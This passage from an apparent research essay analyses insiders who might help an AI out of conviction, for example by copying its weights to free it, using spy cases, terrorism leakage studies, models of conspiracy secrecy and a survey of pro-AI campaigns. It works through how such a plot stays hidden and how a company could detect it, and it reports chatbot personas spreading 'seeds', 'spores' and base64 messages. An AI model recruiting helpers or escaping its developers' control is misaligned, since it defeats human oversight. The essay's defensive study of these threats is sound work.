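A DIA investigator did not interview Montes until November. She gave satisfactory answers, and other officials confirmed her account of the meeting. The investigator could not substantiate the allegations, and four months later the agency completed another routine review and found no cause for concern. The colleague was right to suspect her, but his evidence was mainly her opinions, a suspicious coincidence and a second-hand story.

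In this case, the spy's conviction was visible in political views that many colleagues knew about. But opposing US policy is legal, and many loyal people do it. An agency that investigated everyone with similar views would have had little time for anyone else, and would have punished people for their beliefs. Unexplained wealth is easier to investigate, because investigators can use bank records to establish whether it has an innocent explanation.

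By 1998 the FBI and other agencies were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside US intelligence, who they at first thought most likely worked at the CIA. One of the best leads was that the agent had travelled to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military routinely destroyed passenger records after six months. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also blames rivalry between agencies, personal ill feeling and indifferent managers, and gives at least 11 examples of indifference obstructing information sharing.

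DIA investigators began to focus on Montes in September 2000 and took their evidence to the FBI in October. At first they relied on informal contacts instead of the formal written referral, which may have delayed the case. Once the FBI accepted her as a suspect, the agencies worked together well. Even so, one counterintelligence official told DoD OIG that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

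When FBI agents confronted Montes on 21 September 2001, they told her that a senior official in Cuban intelligence had provided information implicating her. Interrogators sometimes bluff, so this does not prove that the source existed. If it did, someone on the Cuban side helped expose her after nearly 17 years of careful, unpaid spying.

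## How well committed people keep secrets

People who help an AI out of conviction have less reason to sell a secret than people who are paid, but more reason to talk about it. Someone who copied an AI's weights for $500,000 might betray the buyer for a larger sum or a lighter sentence. A believer has less to gain from such a deal, and leaves no payment for investigators to trace. But people with a cause usually want others to share it, so they argue for it and look for allies. They may also want someone they respect to know what they are prepared to do.

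Ana Montes's colleagues knew what she thought of US policy in Nicaragua, but she hid her work for Cuba from them. An engineer could likewise say openly that an AI deserves freedom and tell nobody about a plan to free it. Researchers who study violence call it *leakage* when people reveal, on purpose or by carelessness, that they intend to act. Much of what these researchers know about leakage among committed people comes from studies of terrorists who acted alone.

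### What lone attackers told other people

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorist attacks. In 79% of cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58%, somebody else knew details of the preparations.

Gill (2020), in *The Data Collection Challenge*, says the team took names from earlier studies, a terrorism database, lists of convictions and searches of LexisNexis, a news archive. It included only cases from Western countries, and only those since 1990 because the archive held little about earlier ones. Some of the "lone" actors were pairs, or people who attacked alone after a group had trained them. Three coders separately used public sources to answer more than 180 questions about each person. When the coders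 disagreed, the team relied on the better source, ranking court records highest and personal blogs near the bottom.

News reports seldom mention what an attacker did not do. Fewer than 5% of the answers were a definite "no", so the team generally counted a missing answer as a "no". An attacker who confided in a brother who never spoke to a journalist or a court would count as having told nobody, so the true figures could be higher. Gill and others later used police files from Greater Manchester, which gave broadly similar results but more detail about leakage.

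Other researchers have found both lower and higher rates. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found leakage by 46% of lone attackers, with no significant difference in the rate between religious and right-wing ones. Religious attackers directed 45% of their leakage to friends and family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers, who more often posted online.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases and found that 86% of the attackers had told others about their extremist convictions. Most were poor at keeping their preparations secret and generally gave themselves away months or even years before an attack. However, 43 of the 55 cases came from the earlier set of 119, so this is not an independent check. Schuurman and colleagues also chose those 43 because much was known about their planning. This probably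 raised the 86% figure, since people who talk a lot leave more information behind.

### What anyone could have noticed in time

These percentages overstate how often somebody could have stopped an attack. One reason is that researchers can only study plans that came to light, and plans often come to light because someone talked. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that suspects in averted shootings had leaked their plans significantly more often than people who went on to shoot. The set of 119 lone actors mixes failed plots with completed attacks, so it may make leakage look more common than it is among those who succeed. But leakage came before most of the completed school shootings, so this bias does not explain all of the reported leakage.

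Hindsight also affects which remarks count as warnings. After an attack, reporters and police question everyone who knew the attacker, and a remark that once sounded like bluster now looks like a missed warning. Nobody investigates the same remark when the person who made it never attacks anyone.

Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) looked for people like him in *The Base Rate Study*. They surveyed 2,108 members of an online panel in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. Of these, 22.6% said they knew of somebody else's extremist ideology, and 3.7% said that this person had gone on to commit extremist violence. So about five in six of those who knew of an extremist were not aware of any violence by that person. Even 3.7% is surprisingly high for such a rare crime, which suggests that some respondents used the word "extremist" loosely.

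Leakage is also useless as a warning if it reaches the wrong people or comes too late. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who kill their partners, uses a stricter definition than most, counting a sign only if people who might disapprove could have observed it early enough to intervene. Such people may have no chance to see a post on an extremist forum. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) describes how the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 posted online often but disclosed his intention only moments before he began shooting, too late for anyone to intervene.

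People who hear of a plan in time may keep it to themselves. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* cites American research on 119 students who had some prior knowledge of a school attack. Of these, 82% had heard about it directly from the attacker and did not pass it on. Teenagers often follow a "code of silence" towards adults, and believers may do the same towards an employer they distrust. Reporting someone may not prevent an attack either. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, the teenager who killed three girls in Southport, England, had been referred to government prevention programmes three times.

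Conviction may not be the reason attackers talk. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* tested whether leakage by American mass shooters between 1966 and 2019 was better explained as a cry for help or as a way to seek fame. Leakage was associated with suicidal feelings and earlier counselling, which fits a cry for help, and not with signs of seeking fame. Many mass shooters have no political cause, but lone terrorists may also talk because they are desperate, and a calm believer might keep quiet. None of these studies compared believers with people hired to commit similar crimes, so they can't establish that believers talk more than mercenaries.

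An attacker also needs secrecy only until the attack, which is usually meant to be public. An engineer who copies an AI's weights would have to stay silent for as long as the AI needed to run unnoticed. The engineer would have a strong reason to be discreet, but also years in which to make a mistake. Confiding only in the AI would avoid telling another person, but it might leave a record.

### A formula for how long a secret lasts

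Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a way to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. For a group whose size stays the same, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of members and p is the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If members act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes the secret is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure and assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy.

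His lowest estimate of p is about 4.09 in a million. At that rate, a group of ten has a 0.04% chance of exposure within ten years, and a group of 5,000 has an 18% chance. His highest estimate is 245 in a million, which raises those chances to 2.4% and 99.9%. The result for large groups depends heavily on p, which is very hard to measure.

### Where the estimate of p comes from

Grimes worked backwards from three scandals. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each scandal broke, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. For PRISM, he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives the estimate of 4.09 in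 a million.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen disputes almost every step of Grimes's argument. He objects that Grimes counted an organisation's whole staff as conspirators. Grimes did so deliberately, because a larger group makes p smaller and so favours the conspirators. But if only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the same method would put p at 409 in a million, a hundred times higher.

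Other errors could make p too high. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimate but thinks his generous head counts more than offset it. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted only 25 of the Tuskegee study's 40 years. Grimes started from when penicillin proved to be a cure, because he considered the study unethical from then on, but the officials had been deceiving the men from the start. Using all 40 years reduces the Tuskegee estimate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

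Who did the leaking matters more for committed helpers. Hagen, building on earlier criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, points out that none of the three whistleblowers had joined the conspiracy he exposed. Snowden, Peter Buxtun of the health service and Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI laboratory worked inside the organisations and objected to what they found. Grimes's p therefore reflects how often a disapproving colleague speaks out. A group whose members all joined out of conviction may have no such colleague. Grimes expects p to vary with how deeply members have invested in the conspiracy, although even devoted members can be careless.

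A leak also doesn't always bring change. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. Buxtun, too, complained repeatedly before anyone acted.

Critics of the mathematics include Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and several contributors to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). One fault is that when Grimes assumes the conspirators die off over time, L rises to a peak and then falls, even though the chance that a secret has *already* come out cannot go down. His formula for a group of constant size does not have this fault, and his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrects it by adding up the risk year by year.

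### Paid and committed groups compared

The formula can still help compare groups if the results aren't taken as forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each paid helper has a 2% chance per year of trading the secret for money or leniency and a 1% chance of letting it slip, so p is 3%. A believer's chance of trading it is lower, at 0.5%. A discreet believer also has a 1% chance of letting it slip, so p is 1.5%. A believer who likes to talk about the cause might have a 4% chance of letting it slip, which raises p to 4.5%.

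| Chance of exposure within five years | One person | Four people | Forty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet believers (p = 1.5%) | 7% | 25% | 90% |
| Paid helpers (p = 3%) | 14% | 44% | 97% |
| Talkative believers (p = 4.5%) | 20% | 57% | 99% |

Whether believers keep secrets better than mercenaries depends here on how much they talk, and even more on how many people are involved. A discreet believer working alone has a 7% risk of being found out, half the 14% risk for a lone mercenary. If the believer brings in three equally discreet friends, the risk rises to 25%. A mercenary who needs accomplices faces the same problem but doesn't want to share the fee, while a believer may see every new recruit as a gain for the cause.

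Recruiting also carries a risk that the formula leaves out, since people who refuse may report the approach. If the believer has to approach ten people to find three, and each of the seven who refuse has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 30% chance that at least one will. Montes avoided this risk if she recruited nobody, and the lone engineer can avoid it too.

### Why visible belief is a poor test

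Since believers often make their views known, a company might try to find dangerous insiders by looking for people who sympathise with AI. Even a fairly accurate screen could flag mostly harmless people. Suppose that five of the company's 5,000 employees would act on such views if they had the chance, and that the screen flags 80% of those five and 5% of everybody else. It would flag four of the five, miss the fifth, and wrongly flag about 250 other people, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be dangerous.

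Both rates are probably optimistic. The 80% is close to the share of lone terrorists whose ideology other people knew about, but researchers measured that share afterwards, when they knew whom to ask about. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 4.3% of those asked directly said they held extremist views, which would be 215 people in a company of 5,000. Mild sympathy for AI could be far more common than that among people who chose to work on it, so the screen could flag more than 5% of the harmless employees. If it flagged a fifth of them, the company would have about 1,000 innocent people to investigate.

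Screening people for their beliefs about AI also misses those who have other motives. If two of the five would act for money, their opinions about AI give the company no reason to suspect them.

Schuurman and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by looking for capability as well as intent, since many people make threats and few prepare to carry them out. For example, the company could check which of the 254 people on its list had tried to reach the weights without a work reason. If three of the four dangerous people and 1% of the other 250 had done so, the list would shrink to five or six names, about half of them dangerous. Running the same check on the whole staff would wrongly flag about 50 people, but the company would not need to know anyone's opinions, and the check might also catch insiders who act for money.

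The 250 people on the first list have done nothing wrong. Whether an AI could be owed anything is an open question, and a company that treats "yes" as a sign of danger pressures its staff to say "no". Employees whose job is to study the question would be among those with the most to lose, as would anyone who wanted to report that the company was treating its models badly. Even if the company did nothing more than watch the people it had flagged, many would reasonably fear for their access or their careers.

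Screening could also make believers quieter without making them less committed. The five who would act have the strongest reason to hide their views once they know the company is looking. If half of those the screen would have caught learned to hide them, it would flag two of the five instead of four, while most of the harmless employees would keep speaking freely and stay on the list. Colleagues who might have talked a believer out of a theft would no longer hear about the idea. Lawful campaigning, which gives believers an alternative to crime, would carry some of the same risk as breaking the law. It is hard to say how large these effects would be, but they would all make the company less safe.

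A company can avoid much of this by responding to stated intentions but not to opinions. When an engineer tells a friend that they are going to copy the weights on Friday, the friend is more likely to report it if the company has never punished anyone for saying that the model deserves freedom.

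## How reliable committed people are to those they serve

A handler can usually get more work for less money from a believer than from someone working for the money, and has less reason to fear being outbid. But believers act on their own judgement, and some who lose faith become informers without being paid to. Committed helpers could therefore be hard to deter and still serve an AI badly.

Economists call the handler's difficulty a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal relies on an agent whose aims and effort the principal cannot fully see. Suppose an engineer has promised to copy an AI's weights to an outside server, and nothing arrives. The handler cannot tell whether the security was too good, the engineer lost their nerve, or the engineer went to the police.

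### Why a shared mission saves money

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled organisations such as schools, charities and armies, whose staff may care about the work as well as the pay. In the model, an agent chooses how hard to work, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If the job succeeds, the agent receives a bonus, B. An agent who shares the mission also gains C, the value they place on success itself. With money measured in suitable units, the agent does best to work until

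chance of success = B + C

An agent works just as hard for a dollar of bonus as for a dollar of value they themselves place on success, but the handler pays only for the bonus. If the agent has no good alternative, the handler's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the handler and what it is worth to the agent, so an agent who values success at least as much as the handler gets no bonus.

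Suppose the units are millions of dollars and success is worth $600,000 to the handler. A mercenary, whose C is zero, gets a bonus of $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer with a C of $200,000 gets a bonus of $200,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. After paying the bonus, the handler gains $90,000 on average from the mercenary and $160,000 from the believer.

If the believer and the mercenary both have very good offers elsewhere, the handler has to match those offers. Because of their conviction, the believer then accepts a bonus $200,000 smaller than the mercenary's, but works no harder.

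Besley and Ghatak cite research that found for-profit American hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit ones did. That fits the model, though the two kinds of hospital differ in many other ways.

The model assumes that the handler can see at once who believes, that belief never changes, and that agents decide only how hard to work, not what to do. These assumptions make believers look better than they may be in practice. When Besley and Ghatak let the two sides disagree about the mission, the handler in their example did best by compromising with the agent. If an engineer wants to publish the weights and the handler wants them on one private server, the handler may have to give up some secrecy to keep the engineer willing to help.

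### How groups find committed recruits

In *Inside Rebellion*, a study of civil wars in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, Weinstein starts from the problem that rebel leaders cannot tell which recruits are committed. He divides recruits into *investors*, who accept hardship now for rewards that may come much later, and *consumers*, who want rewards soon. A rebel group with drug money or a foreign sponsor can offer rewards from the start, so it attracts consumers. Joining a poor group is dangerous and brings little more than promises, so consumers mostly stay away.

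Uganda's National Resistance Army, which relied on ethnic ties rather than wealth, had a reputation for restraint. A villager told Weinstein that local councils could report rebels who misbehaved, and that commanders punished the offenders. Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique with an outside patron, was notorious for abduction, rape and mutilation.

The most useful comparison is between two parts of Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist movement. The national organisation punished members' mistakes severely, while its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley, which lived off the drug trade, was known for indiscipline. Both had the same official ideology, so doctrine is unlikely to explain the difference. But drug money could also have corrupted people who joined as believers, or made the committee less dependent on villagers' goodwill. Discipline did not make the national organisation humane. Its leaders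 adopted violence to "cleanse" the countryside, and reliable members carried it out.

A group can also impose hardship on purpose. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict rules about dress, diet and leisure can strengthen a church by putting off people who would enjoy its benefits without contributing. Eli Berman and David Laitin applied this idea to groups such as Hamas and the Taliban in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008). A member who knows of a planned attack could sell the information, which is worth more if the target is important. The group can trust that member only if they would lose more by leaving than they would gain from the sale. Berman and Laitin found that radical religious groups that also provided social services tended to carry out deadlier attacks, as one would expect if members had a lot to lose by leaving.

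On this explanation, members may stay loyal even without unusually strong beliefs, because the group educates their children, supports them when they are ill and includes all their friends. An engineer who works alone to help an AI, and keeps a well-paid job and an ordinary social life, would not depend on the cause in this way.

Demanding sacrifice also stops screening out insincere recruits when there is a lot to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group demands two years of unpaid work, which costs a recruit $80,000 in lost pay. A believer who values membership at $200,000 would accept, and an opportunist who expects to get $30,000 out of the group would refuse. But an opportunist who hopes to leave with something worth $500,000 would also accept, as would an undercover police officer on full salary.

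### What payment does to willing helpers

Besley and Ghatak treat an agent's belief as fixed, so in their model a bonus can only increase effort. Experiments suggest that small payments sometimes reduce effort. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli school pupils from door to door to collect for charity. On average, unpaid pupils collected the most, those promised a payment worth 10% of what they raised collected less, and those promised 1% collected the least. One explanation is that payment made pupils see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

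Whittaker Chambers, a communist who worked as a courier for Soviet intelligence in the 1930s, recalled in his memoir *Witness* that his superior, Boris Bykov, wanted to pay the American officials who were supplying documents. Chambers objected that they were acting on principle and would be insulted. Bykov thought that whoever pays is in charge, and in the end he had Chambers give them expensive rugs.

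Bykov may have been right that payment gives a handler control, even if Chambers was right that it insults believers. A spy who has accepted money has something to hide from their own side and something to lose if they stop. A handler might therefore prefer a believer who takes some money to one who takes none, even if the money makes the believer less enthusiastic.

### When zeal becomes a problem

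Leaders of violent groups often complain that their members are out of control, and some of the trouble comes from members being too committed. In *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, Shapiro (2013) explains why such leaders manage their followers so closely. He gives the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, who in the 1990s scolded operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine.

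David Ervine, a former member of the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, claimed that its leaders would have stopped the violence well before the 1994 ceasefire but feared the rank and file would turn on them. Shapiro notes that this account is self-interested, since it makes the leaders look moderate. He also quotes the memoir of a man alleged to have led the Palestinian group Black September: "diehard extremists are either imbeciles or traitors."

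Even a nonviolent believer can cause this kind of trouble. An engineer whose only task is to copy the weights might also decide to erase the company's copy, so that the company can no longer hold the AI captive. That would set off alarms that copying the weights quietly might have avoided.

Leaders can reduce the risk by demanding reports and approving each step, but opponents can get hold of the messages and records. *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Shapiro's book about how covert groups control their members, examines whether governments can exploit such controls. In 1986, for example, French police found a large store of papers belonging to ETA, the Basque armed group, at a chair factory and used them in a series of damaging raids. The next year they captured one of ETA's leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organisation.

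Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onwards. Of these, 57 described serious conflicts between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. Many of the conflicts had nothing to do with zeal. For example, one al-Qaeda commander accused a colleague of taking 75,000 rupees for a family trip, spending 40,000 on tickets and keeping the rest. The memoirs show that groups of believers have ordinary management problems, but not that believers cause more of them than mercenaries would.

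Shapiro and Siegel argue that secret groups keep records because success depends so much on luck that a leader needs a long record to tell a lazy operative from an unlucky one. Replacements are scarce and risky to recruit, so leaders cannot simply dismiss people. Leaders also die or go to prison, and their successors need to know who has performed well. In their model, leaders sometimes give work to operatives they know are less committed, because the best operatives try harder when they might lose work to someone else.

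Close supervision is more likely to be worth the risk when the helper is wilful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a zealous helper left alone has a 20% chance each year of doing something rash that exposes the plan. Requiring regular reports cuts this to 5%, but the reports themselves have a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The total risk still falls to about 14.5%, so the reports are worthwhile. An obedient helper's chance of a rash act is 6% without reports and 1.5% with them, so the same reports would raise the total risk from 6% to about 11%.

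Groups that start with many zealots may not keep them. In an earlier book chapter, Shapiro points out that people who survive long in terrorist networks tend to be less committed, because they are less likely to volunteer for the most dangerous missions. Those who handle money also tend to be less committed, since their work is safer. A leader may have to supervise both zealots and embezzlers.

### Fritz Kolbe and two paid spies

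Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German Foreign Ministry, was an unusually reliable spy who acted out of conviction. In *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, Camp (2019) recounts that Kolbe gave American intelligence more than 2,600 classified documents between 1943 and the end of the Second World War. They covered German rockets, Japanese military plans and where Germany expected the Allies to land in France. Kolbe hated the Nazis, thought he had a duty to fight them and asked for no money.

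Kolbe's reliability was unclear at first. A British military attaché turned away the friend who approached him on Kolbe's behalf. Someone who offers secrets for nothing could be a provocateur, or could be supplying true but minor information to set up a larger deception. Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence in Switzerland, agreed to meet Kolbe but had him thoroughly investigated.

Dulles later told recruits that an agent should have some motive besides money, such as hatred, passion or revenge. The British Secret Intelligence Service thought an unpaid agent was likely to act independently and become "an infernal nuisance". Camp thinks both views were right about Kolbe. Kolbe repeatedly risked his life for the Allies, but he also alarmed his handlers, for example by suggesting that they send a telegram containing messages and addresses directly to the person looking after his son.

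Throughout his time as a spy, Kolbe and the Americans both wanted Germany to lose the war quickly. His record therefore shows how a believer behaves when the handler serves the same cause, but it is much weaker evidence of what he would have done if their aims had diverged.

Paid spies can also be reliable. Elyesa Bazna, the valet of the British ambassador in Turkey, sold Germany photographs of secret documents for £15,000 a roll of film between October 1943 and March 1944. The documents were genuine, though much of the money was counterfeit. Payment by the roll gave Bazna a reason to keep photographing, and he wasn't committed to a cause that might have led him to do something else.

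But payment does not guarantee obedience. Clyde Conrad, an American soldier in West Germany, earned more than $1 million by selling NATO war plans to Hungary. He boasted of his wealth and tried to interest at least four colleagues in an illegal scheme. One of his recruits, Roderick Ramsay, then enlisted others without telling Conrad.

### How believers become informers

Believers can be loyal to the cause without being loyal to their handler. If they decide that the handler has betrayed the cause, the conviction that made them refuse bribes may lead them to inform on the handler.

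In *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) studied former left-wing guerrillas in Colombia, including 27 who had switched to right-wing paramilitary groups, 506 who had surrendered individually and 49 whom the army had captured. The captured fighters stood in for those who had stayed loyal. About 14% of the sample said they had joined mainly because they believed in the group's ideology, and 17% mainly out of economic need.

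Believers' odds of having switched sides, rather than staying until capture, were more than 80% lower than those of other recruits. For people who had joined out of economic need, the odds were almost four times as high as for others. Believers who felt under more military pressure were even less likely to switch.

For a handler, however, surrender may be as damaging as switching sides, because the Colombian government typically gave fighters who surrendered benefits in exchange for information. Believers were not significantly less likely to surrender than other recruits. The study had only 49 captured fighters for comparison, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it offers no good evidence that belief kept people from leaving and informing.

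Oppenheim and colleagues also report that believers were more likely to leave if their unit took goods from peasants by force, while recruits who had joined out of need were more likely to stay. This makes sense, since the guerrillas claimed to be fighting for the peasants. But only 6.5% of the sample reported such theft. If it was as common among believers as among the rest, about five people in the study were believers who had seen it. The estimated ratios, about 41,000 for surrender and 171,000 for switching sides, are also implausibly large, which often happens when a category is almost empty.

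Two Americans who spied for the Soviet Union show more clearly how disillusion can work. Chambers joined the Communist Party in the 1920s and worked for it for years before he became a courier. By 1938 Stalin's purges had helped destroy his faith, and he feared being killed if he obeyed an order to visit Moscow. He broke with his handlers and hid some of the stolen documents as protection. In September 1939, days after the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany signed their pact, he told a senior State Department official about the spies he knew. Little happened until he testified publicly in 1948. One of the people he named, the former diplomat Alger Hiss, denied the accusations, and a jury convicted him of perjury in 1950.

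Elizabeth Bentley's break had more to do with people. She carried documents from Washington for Jacob Golos, a Soviet agent who was also her lover. After Golos died in 1943, Soviet officers pressed her to hand over his sources, and she resented losing them. The officers offered her money and a medal, but in 1945 she went to the FBI and named dozens of people. She later described a loss of faith, but she was also lonely and afraid of arrest, because other people who knew about Soviet spying had begun to talk.

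Chambers and Bentley both turned without being bribed. Their years of sacrifice for the party did not protect the Soviet networks, because a recruit who makes sacrifices for a cause can still stop believing in it later. But they are famous because they talked, so their cases don't show how often believers do. Kim Philby, one of the Cambridge Five, warned Moscow about Bentley's confession and stayed loyal until he died. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, still defended her spying after her arrest.

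### When events disprove a belief

A handler might hope that believers would become more committed when events contradict their beliefs. The best-known evidence that they would is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. She predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers.

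Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger and colleagues attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that they had been right. Festinger and colleagues expected believers to do this only when they could support one another, and reported that followers who had spent the day alone mostly lost faith.

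In 2025 the historian Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to challenge this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. He found that the group had tried to win converts before the prophecy failed, and that afterwards it soon fell apart and stopped trying. He also found that the researchers had influenced the group they were supposed to observe. For example, Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, and the team had supplied fake psychic messages.

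Kelly's findings remove most of the book's value as evidence that disproof strengthens belief, but they do not prove that believers always give up when they are wrong. After the prediction failed, Martin went on to lead another spiritual group under a new name, so she kept much of her wider belief. A follower can lose faith in a date, a leader or a whole cause, and a handler needs to know which. An engineer who learns that an AI has lied to them may conclude that it does not deserve freedom, or that it lied because it feared deletion.

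### Committed, paid and coerced helpers compared

The table shows what a handler could reasonably expect from each kind of helper. Its entries are judgements, because no study has compared all three doing the same work.

| | Committed helper | Paid helper | Coerced helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | High with little or no pay, while belief lasts | Depends on the pay and on whether the handler can check results | As little as the threat allows |
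| Obedience | Good when orders fit the cause; may refuse other orders or go beyond them | Good on work that pays; may cheat or take side jobs | Good under close watch, poor otherwise |
| Resistance to bribes | High | Low, unless the handler can outbid others | Low; an offer of protection may be enough |
| Likelihood of defection | Low at first; higher if the cause or the handler disappoints them | Higher if payments stop or a better offer comes | High, unless the handler can win them over |

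Money has to keep reaching both a paid helper and everyone who could expose them. John Walker, a US Navy spy, blamed the collapse of his ring on the Soviets for cutting off his money. He said his former wife telephoned the FBI because he could no longer pay her off, according to an interview quoted by Ursula Wilder (2017) in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Walker had reason to blame someone else, but his account shows how a paid arrangement can fail even when nobody has bribed the spy to betray it.

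The coerced column is the least certain. Charney and Irvin regard blackmail as the least reliable way to recruit a spy, but some rebel armies have made coercion work. Gates (2017) notes in *Membership matters* that groups which abduct their recruits keep them about as well as groups of volunteers do, if not better. He attributes this to socialisation. Recruits first obey out of fear, then learn a role, and some come to accept the group's values. Those recruits are closer to committed helpers than coerced ones. Many of the recruits in his cases were children living under the group's constant control, so a blackmailer would find it much harder to socialise an adult with a home and a job through messages alone.

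How long the job lasts also affects which helper suits it. Copying a file might take a few hours, so the engineer's belief needs to last only until the transfer finishes. Running a server for the AI could take years, during which a believer may see the AI do things that change their mind. A paid helper might not care what the AI did, but would expect to be paid every month.

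## Whether these findings hold for helpers of an AI

Public reports do not seem to describe any insider who stole or sabotaged anything for an AI because they believed in it. People who have taken an AI's side so far have mostly argued, posted and petitioned, usually openly. Evidence from militants and spies therefore applies to an AI's helpers only by analogy. Some differences would make an AI's believers less dangerous than a foreign power's, and others would make them more dangerous.

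### What people have done for an AI so far

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing a chatbot called LaMDA for hate speech when he became convinced that it was sentient. Executives rejected the idea. Lemoine said LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and he had found it one. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. He wrote online that he might soon lose his job, and a few days later published a transcript of his conversations with the chatbot. Google dismissed him in July. Just before he lost access to his work account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but according to The Washington Post nobody replied.

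The likely loss of a well-paid job did not stop Lemoine, which fits the claim that believers resist threats. But he acted openly. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he could achieve that only by persuading other people.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of online accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. Their owners believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A typical user began posting long manifestos that the chatbot had written about its own consciousness. Many spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved "spores", files that would let a persona continue on another model, and others campaigned for AI rights. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to end up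 in the training data of future models. Trying to influence a model this way is a mild form of action against its developer, though closer to such action than a petition is.

Moderators of ordinary forums removed many of these posts, and Lopez found it disconcerting how little this deterred the users, who often set up their own forums. But a deleted post is a trivial penalty, so their persistence is hardly evidence that prison wouldn't deter them. Nearly all the activity was public. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of encoding text, and the people relaying the messages probably no longer knew what was in them. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence.

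One commenter on the essay thought these users were simply trying to help a being they believed to be in trouble. Lopez agreed that they acted mostly from altruism and curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also inflated their sense of importance. Lopez had no comparison group, so the essay can't show how common such users are.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was much larger. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it there on 13 February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of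 the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% wanted access to the model. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for instance through release of the weights. Such a release would let users lawfully obtain what the engineer in the earlier examples would steal. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of the results.

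This campaign was also public. It issued a press release, and its petition had 21,900 signatures by mid-February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). The technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users were planning protests outside OpenAI's headquarters. People who took part gave up time and perhaps faced some ridicule, but they did not lose their jobs or liberty. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez uses, that would still be 190,000 people, none of whom is known to have tried to steal the model.

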